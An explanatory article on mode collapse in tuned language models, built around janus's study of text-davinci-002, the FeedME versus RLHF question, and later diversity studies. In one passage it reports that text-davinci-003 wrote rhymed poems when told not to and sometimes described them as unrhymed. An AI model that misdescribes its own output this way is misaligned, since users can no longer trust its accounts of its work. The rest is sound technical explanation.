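# Mode collapse in tuned language models and janus's "Mysteries of mode collapse"

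## Language models as probability distributions, and how tuning changes them

In research on language models, mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates probability on a few completions or patterns where many would be reasonable. It appears in tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, which developers make by further training a text predictor to follow instructions or to produce answers people prefer. A user who asks such a model the same open-ended question twenty times may get nearly the same answer each time. Much of the term's popularity in this field dates from November 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a set of observations on a model that OpenAI then offered to paying customers.

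### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", the model might give "mat" a probability of 0.7, "sofa" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1. A real model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens. A separate sampling step then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back to the model, repeating until the answer is complete.

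The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so small differences in token probability compound. If every token in a 20-token sentence has probability 0.99, the model will produce that exact sentence in about 82 out of 100 samples. If every token has probability 0.7, it will do so less than once in a thousand samples.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities $p_i$, in bits, it is

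$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. For three tokens, it peaks at about 1.58 bits, when each has a probability of one third. The cat example has an entropy of 1.16 bits.

Most sampling software also has a temperature setting, $T$, which reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and divides by the total, so that the results again sum to 1:

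$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 2$ this means taking square roots, which turns the three probabilities into 0.837, 0.447 and 0.316. Dividing each by their sum, 1.600, gives the last row below. At $T = 0.5$ it means squaring the probabilities.

| Temperature | "mat" | "sofa" | "roof" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.907 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.16 |
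| 2 | 0.523 | 0.279 | 0.198 | 1.47 |

As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and "temperature 0" in practice means always choosing the most likely token. Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens, and its effect is reversible. For example, if a distribution is sharpened with $T = 0.5$, sampling from the result at $T = 2$ restores the original. If tuning only lowered a model's effective temperature, a user could therefore recover the lost variety by raising the sampling temperature.

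### Why prediction rewards calibration

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. It learns its probabilities by minimizing a penalty. The penalty at each position in the training text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose that people who write "The cat sat on the" continue with "mat" 70 percent of the time, "sofa" 20 percent and "roof" 10 percent. A model that gives exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.16 bits, which is the entropy of the text itself. Any other set of probabilities has a higher average loss. An even split averages 1.58 bits. An overconfident model, with 0.98 on "mat" and 0.01 on each of the others, has almost no loss when the next word is "mat" but a loss of 6.6 bits when it isn't, which averages to 2.01 bits.

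A model with this property is calibrated, meaning that about one in five of the tokens it gives a 20 percent probability turn out to be the next token. Janus wrote that training on prediction favors a model whose entropy is "as high as possible while fitting the data", so a well-trained base model should be as uncertain as its training text is unpredictable. Real base models fall somewhat short of this ideal (janus mentions their bias toward repetition), but sampling one several times from a short prompt usually gives quite different continuations, because the prompt leaves open who is writing, why, and what happened before the text began.

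### Imitating answers, then optimizing for preference

Base models are awkward to use. Someone who types a question may get back more questions, because many web pages contain lists of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, a family of tuned models that OpenAI made to fix this. OpenAI started from GPT-3, its 2020 base model, and applied two kinds of tuning in sequence.

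Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate chosen answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, and trained GPT-3 on the results. The dataset had about 13,000 prompts, most written by the contractors and the rest submitted by users of OpenAI's models. SFT uses the same scoring rule as pretraining, but applies it to a small set of approved answers instead of text from the web. In principle, SFT therefore also rewards calibration, but to whatever variety the approved answers contain.

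In practice, OpenAI trained past the calibrated point. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes, although its loss on held-out demonstrations showed overfitting after just one. They continued because further passes raised the human ratings. So even before any reinforcement learning began, people liked the answers better as the model got worse at predicting what a contractor would have written.

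Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the SFT model and relies on comparisons. A labeler ranks several answers that models wrote to the same prompt. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer.

The developers then use these pairs to fit a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Training adjusts these numbers until the difference between two answers' rewards matches the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. Labelers should prefer an answer that scores one point higher than another about 73 percent of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88 percent of the time. OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so the training data is noisy.

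An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then trains the model against the reward model. The model writes a full answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges the answers during this loop. Unrestrained, this process would push the model toward whatever the reward model overrates, so Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. At each token, the penalty compares the probabilities under the model in training and the SFT model, and lowers the reward as they drift apart. A heavier penalty keeps the tuned model closer to the SFT model and limits how far it can follow the reward.

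The penalty is measured against the SFT model, so if SFT has already narrowed the output, the penalty does nothing to widen it again. The final InstructGPT models had one link back to the original distribution, because the developers mixed some updates from ordinary next-token prediction into PPO. They did this to repair drops in performance on standard language benchmarks, not to preserve variety.

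In OpenAI's evaluation, labelers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the GPT-3 model of the same size 85 percent of the time. But the tuning also changed what a high probability means. In a base model, it reflects how often people write a given continuation, while after RLHF it also reflects how highly the reward model rates that continuation.

### From image generators to language models

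In statistics, a mode is a peak in a distribution. The term "mode collapse" comes from work on image generators called generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, two neural networks compete. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) and warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator turns too many different random inputs into the same output, so its outputs lack the diversity of the data.

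Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) uses the later name. He wrote that complete collapse is rare in practice but partial collapse is common. A generator may produce many images with the same color scheme, for example, or several views of the same dog. He illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of separate clusters of points. The generator covered one cluster at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one. Collapse may happen because the generator in effect moves last. Its best reply is then to send every input to the single point that the discriminator currently rates most likely to be real.

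In janus's post, "mode collapse" means "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns" in tuned GPT models. The symptom is similar to mode collapse in GANs, but it develops differently. A collapsed GAN has failed to learn or retain the range of its training images while training against a discriminator. A language model has learned a wide range of text before tuning starts, so it is natural to measure its narrowness against its own base model. Researchers mostly had to judge GAN collapse by looking at samples, because a GAN has no explicit representation of its output probabilities, but OpenAI's interface displayed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so janus could see the concentration directly.

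Later writers have used the term "mode collapse" more broadly. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) applies it to the authorial voice implied by a model's stories, on the view that early models could write from many perspectives but alignment work has since imposed consistent personae. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website, applies it to both image and text generators. Its examples include the recognizable "Midjourney look" and chatbots that won't write unrhymed poetry. The separate term "model collapse" refers to the degradation of models trained on the output of earlier models.

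### janus, the post and the OpenAI models

janus began experimenting with GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 and spent hundreds of hours on it, according to *Preface to simulacra and simulators*, an introduction to janus's collected essays by a former housemate. Out of this came the Loom, a program that generates several continuations of a text and lets the user choose which branches to extend. So did the idea for which janus is best known, that a base model works as a simulator: the prompt sets the starting conditions, and each sample is one way in which the document might have unfolded. Someone who spends months growing branches from a base model has a good sense of how widely they normally spread, and would notice quickly when they stopped spreading.

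The work on mode collapse took place at Conjecture, an AI alignment company. Ian McKenzie and Nicholas Dupuis, collaborators on a related project, contributed ideas and experiments. Conjecture's copy of the post is dated November 8, 2022, and the post also appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked forums where much alignment research first appears. Its original title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". janus dropped the last three words after learning that OpenAI had trained the model with a method other than RLHF. In a later review on LessWrong, janus judged that the post's biggest contribution was popularizing a phrase for the concept.

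Four OpenAI models matter to the story, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Model | Type | Available from |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters | June 2020 |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model of the later GPT-3.5 series | March 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned model, the main subject of janus's post | March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned model, trained with RLHF | November 28, 2022 |

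Most of janus's comparisons are between davinci and text-davinci-002. janus acknowledged in a footnote that this pairing is imperfect, because the base of text-davinci-002 was more likely code-davinci-002, which is probably the base of text-davinci-003 as well. A difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore come from the newer base model rather than from tuning. However, janus found that when asked for random numbers, code-davinci-002 gave predictions that were typically very similar to davinci's, which suggests that the change of base mattered little on that task at least.

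Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison. In *GPT-4 API general availability*, OpenAI announced that davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 would be unavailable from January 4, 2024. It named davinci-002 as the replacement for davinci, but this is a different model from any of the four above. The evidence on text-davinci-002 now consists of what janus and others recorded while it was available.

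## What janus observed in text-davinci-002

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus's basic method was to give davinci and text-davinci-002 the same prompt, sample several completions from each and compare them. The software colored each token by its probability, from red (least likely) to green (most likely), so a collapsed answer appeared almost entirely green.

### A stock answer about bugs

The first prompt was the question "Are bugs real?" With both models at temperature 1, davinci's completions varied widely, while nearly all the text-davinci-002 completions that janus showed followed one template, in which the question has no one definitive answer. Many tokens in the template had probabilities above 99 percent. "Are AIs real?" and many similar questions produced almost the same text.

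However, the template was less dominant than the post makes it seem. A commenter who ran the bare question found that 38 percent of answers began with "Yes", usually followed by "bugs are real". Another 36 percent began with "There", which usually led to some version of the template, and 12 percent were just "Bugs are real." A second commenter got the same result and said the post had given the impression that the template's share was closer to 90 percent. On this prompt, the model had narrowed to a few stock answers, and the correct answer was more common than the evasive one.

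Janus first suspected overfitting. OpenAI's tuning data probably contained diplomatic answers to controversial questions, and a strange question about bugs might look enough like a controversial one to trigger the same reply. If so, the collapse would be confined to prompts that resemble the tuning data.

### Stories that end too soon

The fiction that text-davinci-002 wrote changed janus's mind. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and said he had found it a lawyer. Janus asked text-davinci-002 for stories told by this lawyer as greentexts, a 4chan genre of short lines about a narrator called "anon". Many samples ended in nearly the same way, with anon walking out just as the story was getting started.

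Janus then restarted the sampling from a slightly later point in the story, and the endings were still essentially the same. They differed mainly in the mood of the Google employees after anon left, which was usually "disappointed" or "relieved", and once "crestfallen".

OpenAI's tuning data is unlikely to have contained many 4chan stories about chatbots that hire lawyers, let alone many that all end with an anticlimax, so overfitting to particular examples seems a poor explanation. Janus concluded that the collapse generalizes, with a fairly small amount of tuning narrowing the model's output even on kinds of text that the tuning hardly covered.

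### Random numbers and a loaded die

Asking for a random number is a cleaner test because the ideal distribution is known. In the main prompt, janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100 and then wrote the start of an answer, stopping just before the number. The next-token probabilities then show the model's whole distribution over numbers without sampling.

Davinci's distribution was fairly flat, with 42 slightly more likely than other numbers. On this prompt, text-davinci-002 made 97 much more likely than any other number. Across other prompts with the same range, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10 and 70 percent. An even distribution over 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.7 bits, while one with 70 percent on a single number has at most 2.9 bits.

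Small changes in wording usually didn't change text-davinci-002's top number but could reorder the numbers below it, while a completely different prompt often changed the top number. Davinci's distribution barely changed under small changes in wording. Putting the word "random" in the request made both models' distributions flatter.

Janus saw a possible flaw in this test, since people are bad at making up random numbers and a model that accurately predicts a human answer should be biased too. To avoid this problem, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still favored one outcome, this time the highest number. A commenter who later tried a six-sided die measured a probability of more than 73 percent for a six, compared with 17 percent for a fair die.

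West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, ran a more systematic version of the number test on Meta's Llama 3.1. They compared the base model with four tuned versions of it, at sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Each model had to produce a random integer from 0 to 10, and the researchers collected 1,500 valid answers from each. All the tuned models favored 7, and Meta's own tuned version, Llama-Instruct, gave it most of the time. 7 was also the base models' most common answer, but the tuned models were at least roughly ten times further from uniform by a standard statistical measure. Tuning therefore probably amplified a bias that was already present. This differs from janus's finding that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers looked unrelated to davinci's. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its smaller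 counterpart.

When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in a row, the totals became much more even, but mostly because the tuned models didn't repeat numbers. Ten fair draws from 11 possible values are all different only about once in 650 tries. Every tuned model most often produced a list with no repeats, while the base models, like true random draws, most often produced three repeats.

In some games, an opponent can exploit this kind of predictability. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their move probabilities and always chose the best counter. A player who picks at random breaks even against such an opponent. Per hundred games, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won, and Llama-Instruct lost 50 more than it won.

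The researchers also collected four-line poems. The five printed Llama-Instruct poems about coffee have only two different first lines, "Rich aroma fills the air" and "Steaming cup, aromatic delight", and all five about sleep open with "Softly". The base model's five poems on each topic all begin differently. In four small contests of 15 poems each, human judges always chose a base-model poem as the most original but never as the most pleasant. Models two years newer than text-davinci-002 still seem to produce templates similar to the lawyer's exit.

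### A simulator with fewer worlds, or an agent

The lawyer stories led janus to claim more broadly that text-davinci-002 no longer seemed to work as a simulator, which samples among the possible worlds that fit a prompt. The model gave nearly all its probability to one specific outcome and almost none to most other continuations that fit the story, even accurate and harmless ones that OpenAI had no reason to discourage. Janus wrote that this behavior resembled that of "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", but did not claim to know what the resemblance meant. Something with a goal tends to reach the same end by different routes, and a simulator has no such end.

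Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, suggests that the simulator view could explain these results without any agent. On this view, a base model has a prior over worlds, meaning a set of probabilities for the kind of world a document might come from. Suppose developers then train it on text that is unusually polite and neutral. Its prior shifts toward worlds where such text is much more common than in ours, and also narrows, because the new training carries a lot of weight. In a world with little open conflict, a lawyer is more likely to leave a hostile meeting than to stay and fight, and leaving is also more likely than the meeting suddenly turning friendly. So the model is still simulating when it ends the story early.

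This reply makes the stories less mysterious, but janus's data can't distinguish between the two readings, because both predict that samples will concentrate on one outcome. Jozdien conceded that the idea might explain too much, and called its account of the random numbers shaky. It is hard to see why random numbers would be more biased in a politer world.

The readings might differ in what they predict would undo the collapse. If text-davinci-002 was still a simulator, a prompt that clearly belongs to a different kind of document should bring the variety back. Some of janus's prompts did, but an agent whose goal depends on the prompt could behave the same way.

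### Why a higher temperature does not restore the variety

When janus described these results, some people asked whether tuning had simply lowered the model's effective temperature, in which case a higher sampling temperature would undo the effect. Janus tested this on the bugs question. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers were much the same as before. At 1.9, they soon became incoherent, but they followed the usual template until the first nonsense token.

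An invented distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose that at some point in an answer one token has a probability of 0.99. Ten other plausible tokens have 0.00099 each, and 50,000 nonsense tokens have 0.000000002 each. Applying the temperature formula gives each group these shares:

| Temperature | Top token | Ten plausible tokens | 50,000 nonsense tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% |
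| 1.4 | 91% | 6.5% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

At a temperature of 1.4, the top token still dominates. At 1.9, about half of all sampled tokens are nonsense, and fewer than one in a thousand ten-token passages would contain no nonsense. No temperature in between works either. The combined share of the ten plausible tokens peaks at about 11 percent, near a temperature of 1.75, where the share of nonsense is already 31 percent.

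The reason is that temperature treats all gaps alike. It changes the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities in the same way:

$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{1/T}$$

In the example, the top token is 1,000 times as likely as each plausible one. A temperature of about 10 reduces that gap to a factor of two. But it also shrinks the gap between a plausible token and a nonsense token from a factor of 495,000 to less than four, and there are 5,000 times as many nonsense tokens as plausible ones. A user wants to narrow the first gap and keep the second, and a single temperature can't do both.

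Janus considered a more selective repair, which would lower the probability of any extremely likely token and redistribute the difference among the others. This fails because some tokens should be nearly certain, such as the second half of a long word. Telling which near-certain tokens to correct would require understanding the text.

The random-number results are separate evidence that tuning did not simply change the temperature. A temperature change alone would have preserved the base model's ranking of the numbers, but text-davinci-002's ranking looked unrelated to the rankings of both davinci and code-davinci-002, which is more likely to be its base model.

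West and Potts reached a similar result with a more careful procedure. For each of their smaller tuned models, they raised the temperature in steps, up to 3, until the entropy of the next token was at least as high as the base model's. Even then, the tuned model's numbers were further from uniform than the base model's in every case. The extra randomness had gone largely to tokens that weren't valid answers.

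Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, objected to a different part of janus's argument. In a comment on the post, he suggested that tuning mostly teaches a model to give the answer it would give at temperature 0, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. The spread of the collapse to unfamiliar prompts such as the lawyer stories would then need no special explanation. He wrote that scaling up all the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, would produce the same generalization. Doubling all the logits has the same effect as halving the temperature, so the model would favor its most likely tokens more strongly on every prompt, including prompts unlike any in the tuning data.

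Christiano thought tuning did more than scale logits, noting that it also avoids some of the faults that base models show at temperature 0. The temperature tests rule out uniform scaling as a full description of what tuning did to text-davinci-002, but they don't refute his narrower point that a broad tendency toward the most likely answer would show up in stories as well as in factual questions. This point weakens the inference from the lawyer stories to some deeper change in how the model works.

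### Editing an answer midway

Janus gave more weight to text-davinci-002's behavior over a whole passage than to its probabilities at any one token. Some of the model's templates seemed to be attractors, endings that the text returned to even after someone changed it partway through.

To test this, janus generated an answer to a variant of the bugs question, changed a few words in the middle, deleted everything after the change and let the model continue. Both generations used temperature 0, which removes chance from sampling, so any difference in the new ending must come from the edit. The original answer ended by leaving it up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real.

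The first edit replaced "there" with "bugs" at the start of an early clause. The new text followed grammatically from the edit, then drifted back to almost the same last sentence, with its parts in a different order. *Mysteries of mode collapse* then describes a more disruptive edit, in which janus made the answer claim that some people think bugs are real because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The continuation fit this odd remark and ended with exactly the same sentence as the original.

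After several more edits, one answer left out the line about individual choice and concluded that bugs are probably real. Most of its tokens still had very high probabilities, so the edit had moved the model from one confident answer to another without restoring any variety.

Attractors help explain why a temperature of 1.4 made so little difference. In the invented distribution, the chance that a 20-token sentence consists entirely of top tokens falls from 82 percent to about 14 percent at that temperature. Most samples would therefore stray from the template somewhere, but if the text tends to return to it, the reader still sees the same answer with slightly different wording.

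The comparison with the base model is weaker here than in the other tests. Janus reported finding no such attractors in davinci, even at low temperatures, but the post shows no matching set of edits for it. Jozdien doubted that the behavior was new, because if someone interrupts a wedding toast with "you are a murderer", the text is also likely to become wholesome again soon, as wedding toasts usually are. On this view, tuning strengthens an ordinary tendency toward typical text. Text-davinci-002 had different attractors for different prompts, while some models that developers optimized much more heavily had one attractor for almost every prompt.

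### Prompts that avoided the collapse

Some prompts drew varied completions from text-davinci-002, closer to those of a base model. Janus found that collapse was most likely with questions and instructions, the formats that OpenAI had used in tuning. It was also common where the model could continue by copying or lightly adapting earlier text. For instance, when a prompt contained a summary, text-davinci-002 tended to repeat it almost verbatim, while davinci did not. The lawyer stories fit neither pattern.

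The best remedy for the random numbers was to have the model continue a Python interpreter session. When the next line was supposed to be the output of a random-number function, text-davinci-002's distribution became fairly flat, flatter than davinci's but less flat than code-davinci-002's. The same code worked much less well inside a chat. So the tuned model could still spread its probability over many numbers, but whether it did depended on the kind of document the prompt resembled, which fits Jozdien's reading. Another commenter offered a similar explanation, that tuning fixes who is speaking but teaches the model little about the output of a Python program, so the base model's predictions remain in that context.

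Varied examples also helped. Riley Goodside, known for his prompt experiments, had asked GPT-3 to describe the shapes of letters and received jumbled accounts of rectangles, straight lines and curves. Janus recognized the style of text-davinci-002 and wrote a prompt with several sample descriptions, each taking a different approach to its letter. The model then described other letters fairly accurately. On this task, a template was at least partly responsible for errors that had looked like missing knowledge.

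Sometimes a plain instruction was enough to get better output. When a commenter asked text-davinci-002 to answer "clearly and concisely" whether bugs are real, the probability of a straightforward answer rose above 95 percent. The instruction improved the quality of the answers but not their variety. Another commenter got decent greentexts by asking for a long one.

Because these escapes were easy, it is hard to say how common mode collapse was in ordinary use. Janus chose the prompts by hand, often because something odd had already happened, and did not sample them systematically, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. The measurements taken directly from the model's token probabilities, such as the number tests, are reliable. But nearly all the measurements concern one tuned model, and *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a retest from March 2023, found that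 the results did not carry over to its successor, text-davinci-003.

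## Which training method narrows the output

In the original title, janus blamed RLHF for the collapse, which was the natural reading of OpenAI's own account of its models. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (OpenAI, 2022) introduced InstructGPT to customers, named RLHF as the core technique and announced that the resulting models were now the default on OpenAI's interface. In a footnote, however, OpenAI wrote that the deployed models were updated versions that used the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication. Ten months later, janus knew of no such publication.

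Janus and many others had missed the footnote. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus recalled talking for months with dozens of people about behavior "due to RLHF" without anyone objecting. Some of those people seemed likely to know how OpenAI had trained the model, and janus may have taken their silence for confirmation. The behavior also made RLHF look likely, since reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. The reasoning was therefore partly circular, because the behavior that RLHF was meant to explain also served as evidence that OpenAI had used it.

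The correction appeared on November 19, 2022, eleven days after the original post. Janus had heard from "multiple credible sources" that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and found the footnote the same day. Janus left the body of the post unchanged and asked readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it named RLHF as the model's training. The post also described narrow output from two models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF, so RLHF remained a possible cause, but the correction meant that at least one other method could have a similar effect.

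### FeedME and the models behind its examples

A commenter on the correction soon pointed to OpenAI's model index for researchers, a page that listed the company's models and their training methods. It gave the method behind text-davinci-002 the name FeedME. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Existing models write answers to prompts.
2. Human labelers score each answer for overall quality, and OpenAI keeps those with a score of 7 out of 7.
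3. OpenAI combines these answers with demonstrations that people wrote.
4. The model in training learns to imitate the combined set by ordinary next-token prediction.

FeedME is supervised fine-tuning. Like RLHF, it uses human judgments, but only to choose the training examples, and no reward model scores the new model's answers during training. One commenter thought this made unwanted attractors less likely to arise in FeedME itself. In RLHF, the reward changes what the model writes next, and training then acts on that new writing, whereas in fine-tuning the examples stay fixed.

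However, selecting examples can also narrow the output. Suppose that half of the existing models' answers to some question are evasive, and that labelers rate 60 percent of the evasive answers a 7 but only 20 percent of the direct ones. Evasive answers then make up 75 percent of the examples, and a model that imitates them perfectly will be evasive 75 percent of the time. If OpenAI collected new answers from that model and filtered them in the same way, the share would rise to 90 percent, and after a third round to 96 percent. These numbers are invented, but repeated filtering and imitation can concentrate a model's output in this way without any reinforcement learning.

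It therefore matters which models generated the examples. A participant in the discussion asked Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's January announcement. Leike answered that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few from base models, if any. He did not say how OpenAI had trained the earlier models. Some may have been trained with RLHF, and others only on human demonstrations or through earlier rounds of FeedME. If an RLHF model already gave the stock answer about bugs, and labelers liked that answer, text-davinci-002 could have learned it from the examples. RLHF would then be the origin of the collapse even though OpenAI never applied it to this model. Outsiders could not check this because they had neither the examples nor the models that generated them.

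In 2025 a LessWrong user accused OpenAI of lying about the training method. Another user replied that OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model in its RLHF paper, but conceded that anyone who did not read the documentation very carefully would believe it was. This user also conceded that the company, unlike individual researchers, had done little to clear up the confusion. The accuser then asked for one example of someone who had read the documents correctly before the index appeared.

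OpenAI disclosed in the footnote that the methods differed, so "misleading" is a better description than "false". But "slightly different" was a considerable understatement, because FeedME leaves out the reward model and the reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had presented on the same page as the core of its approach.

### The retest on an RLHF model

OpenAI released text-davinci-003 nine days after the correction. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that this model did go through RLHF. Scale, a data company, had helped supply the human feedback. Outsiders could now compare two models that were tuned by different methods and probably shared a base model. The comparison was imperfect because OpenAI trained each model on the best data it had at the time, so the data may have differed as well as the method.

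On March 20, 2023, Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published a retest titled *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. It reports that text-davinci-002 favored 97 on janus's main random-number prompt, but text-davinci-003 did not. The retest also compared the entropy of both models and the base model, code-davinci-002, on four prompts and found no consistent order. On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy. That result is weaker evidence because text-davinci-002 seems not to have answered with a number in the requested range.

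Two of the four prompts were also unlikely to reveal a collapse in any model. They imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already found that text-davinci-002 spread its probability fairly well in a Python session. The other two prompts came from janus's post.

The retest also challenged the example of LaMDA's lawyer. The researchers gave davinci the opening of the greentext, up to a line in which anon explains that machines have no rights, and sampled ten completions. Someone left within a few lines in six of them, three more repeated endlessly, and one did neither. The departure that had seemed strange in text-davinci-002 was also common in an untuned model.

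But the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output. At that setting, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about ten times as likely. The result fits Christiano's suggestion that tuning pushes a model toward the answer it would give at temperature 0. Leaving may already have been the most likely ending, and a low temperature may have brought it out in davinci much as tuning did in text-davinci-002. The result does not show that davinci's stories were equally narrow under ordinary sampling.

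The retest's explanation for the numbers was the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks. But in InstructGPT, that penalty could not restore any variety that SFT had already removed. The retest also included an argument against the idea that text-davinci-002 got its habits from training examples generated by RLHF models, which was that text-davinci-003 did not have those habits. This inference is weak because text-davinci-003 came out eight months after text-davinci-002, so it cannot have generated the examples, and an earlier RLHF model may have behaved differently.

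### Varied words, similar answers

In a comment on the retest, Gwern found its conclusion hard to reconcile with the experience of using the models. Text-davinci-003 kept writing rhymed poems even when told not to, and sometimes described them as unrhymed. Gwern had also spent a few hours trying to get it to write waka, a kind of Japanese verse, without getting one usable poem. Its waka did not rhyme, but they all read like greeting cards. Text-davinci-002 varied its topics easily and sometimes switched to another form. Gwern tentatively ranked davinci first for variety, followed by text-davinci-002 and then text-davinci-003.

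These are one user's impressions, but Scale noticed a similar change and considered it an improvement. When its testers asked for a rhyming poem, text-davinci-003 wrote one, while text-davinci-002 largely failed to rhyme. Whether the change is an improvement for a given customer depends on whether they want rhyme or free verse.

Gwern also thought text-davinci-002 was easier to steer with examples. Scale's results on a different task are compatible with that. With four labeled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 correctly classified 91.6 percent of 250 restaurant and business reviews, compared with 87.2 percent for text-davinci-003. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was far ahead, and adding them lowered its accuracy. Still, accuracy at classifying reviews is weak evidence of how varied a model's poems are.

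Another objection was that the retest measured the entropy of the next token, and a model can be uncertain about every next word yet still tell the same story each time. Suppose a story has ten points at which the model chooses evenly among four phrasings. Each choice has an entropy of 2 bits, and together they allow more than a million different texts. If the choices affect only the wording, all of those texts tell the same story. Gwern's example was an RLHF model whose stories kept ending in wedding parties. Its entropy at each token might look normal because many different sequences of words can lead to a wedding.

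Gwern suggested comparing whole answers with embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. The retest's author replied that an attempt with OpenAI's embedding model had failed because the model gave similar completions very different numbers. The author also denied having meant that janus's results were wrong.

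OpenAI published its GPT-4 technical report that same month, just after the retest's author had finished writing. The author acknowledged in the retest that the report showed poorer calibration and lower entropy after RLHF. This was good evidence that RLHF models can be overconfident, but it didn't show whether RLHF narrows a model more than imitation does. Answering that would require measuring the same model after each stage of training on known data.

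### Following one model through its training

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, from 2024, examines how each tuning step changes a model's diversity. Other researchers reached different answers to the same question. Some blamed supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for the narrowing in reasoning tasks, while others blamed the reward stage in creative tasks or direct preference optimization (DPO) in stories. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

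*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) makes a much fuller comparison. It uses Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released both the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. The study covers 13 of these copies, each with 7 billion parameters, and 15 tasks ranging from math and code to stories and contested questions. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt at a temperature of 0.6.

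The 13 models belong to three lines with a common base model:

- **Think** learned to reason step by step before answering. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- **Instruct** answers directly. Its SFT stage used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and it then went through DPO and reinforcement learning too.
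- **RL-Zero** skipped SFT and DPO. Its developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

To measure semantic diversity, the researchers computed an embedding of each answer and averaged the distance between all pairs of answers to the same prompt. They removed Think's reasoning first, so the scores reflect only its final answers. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

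| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of output diversity in both lines that used it, so imitation alone can narrow a model severely. This makes the mode collapse in text-davinci-002 much less mysterious than it seemed in 2022. DPO reduced diversity far more in Instruct than in Think, but Think had little left to lose by then. The loss at any one stage therefore depends partly on the earlier stages, so it isn't a fixed measure of how much a method narrows output.

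Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT model rather than the base model, so its figures need particular care. Think's SFT model had kept only 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT stage raised this to 62 percent. SFT therefore narrowed the output with one dataset and widened it with another. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how many sources the examples came from, but note that retraining an already narrow model may have its own effects.

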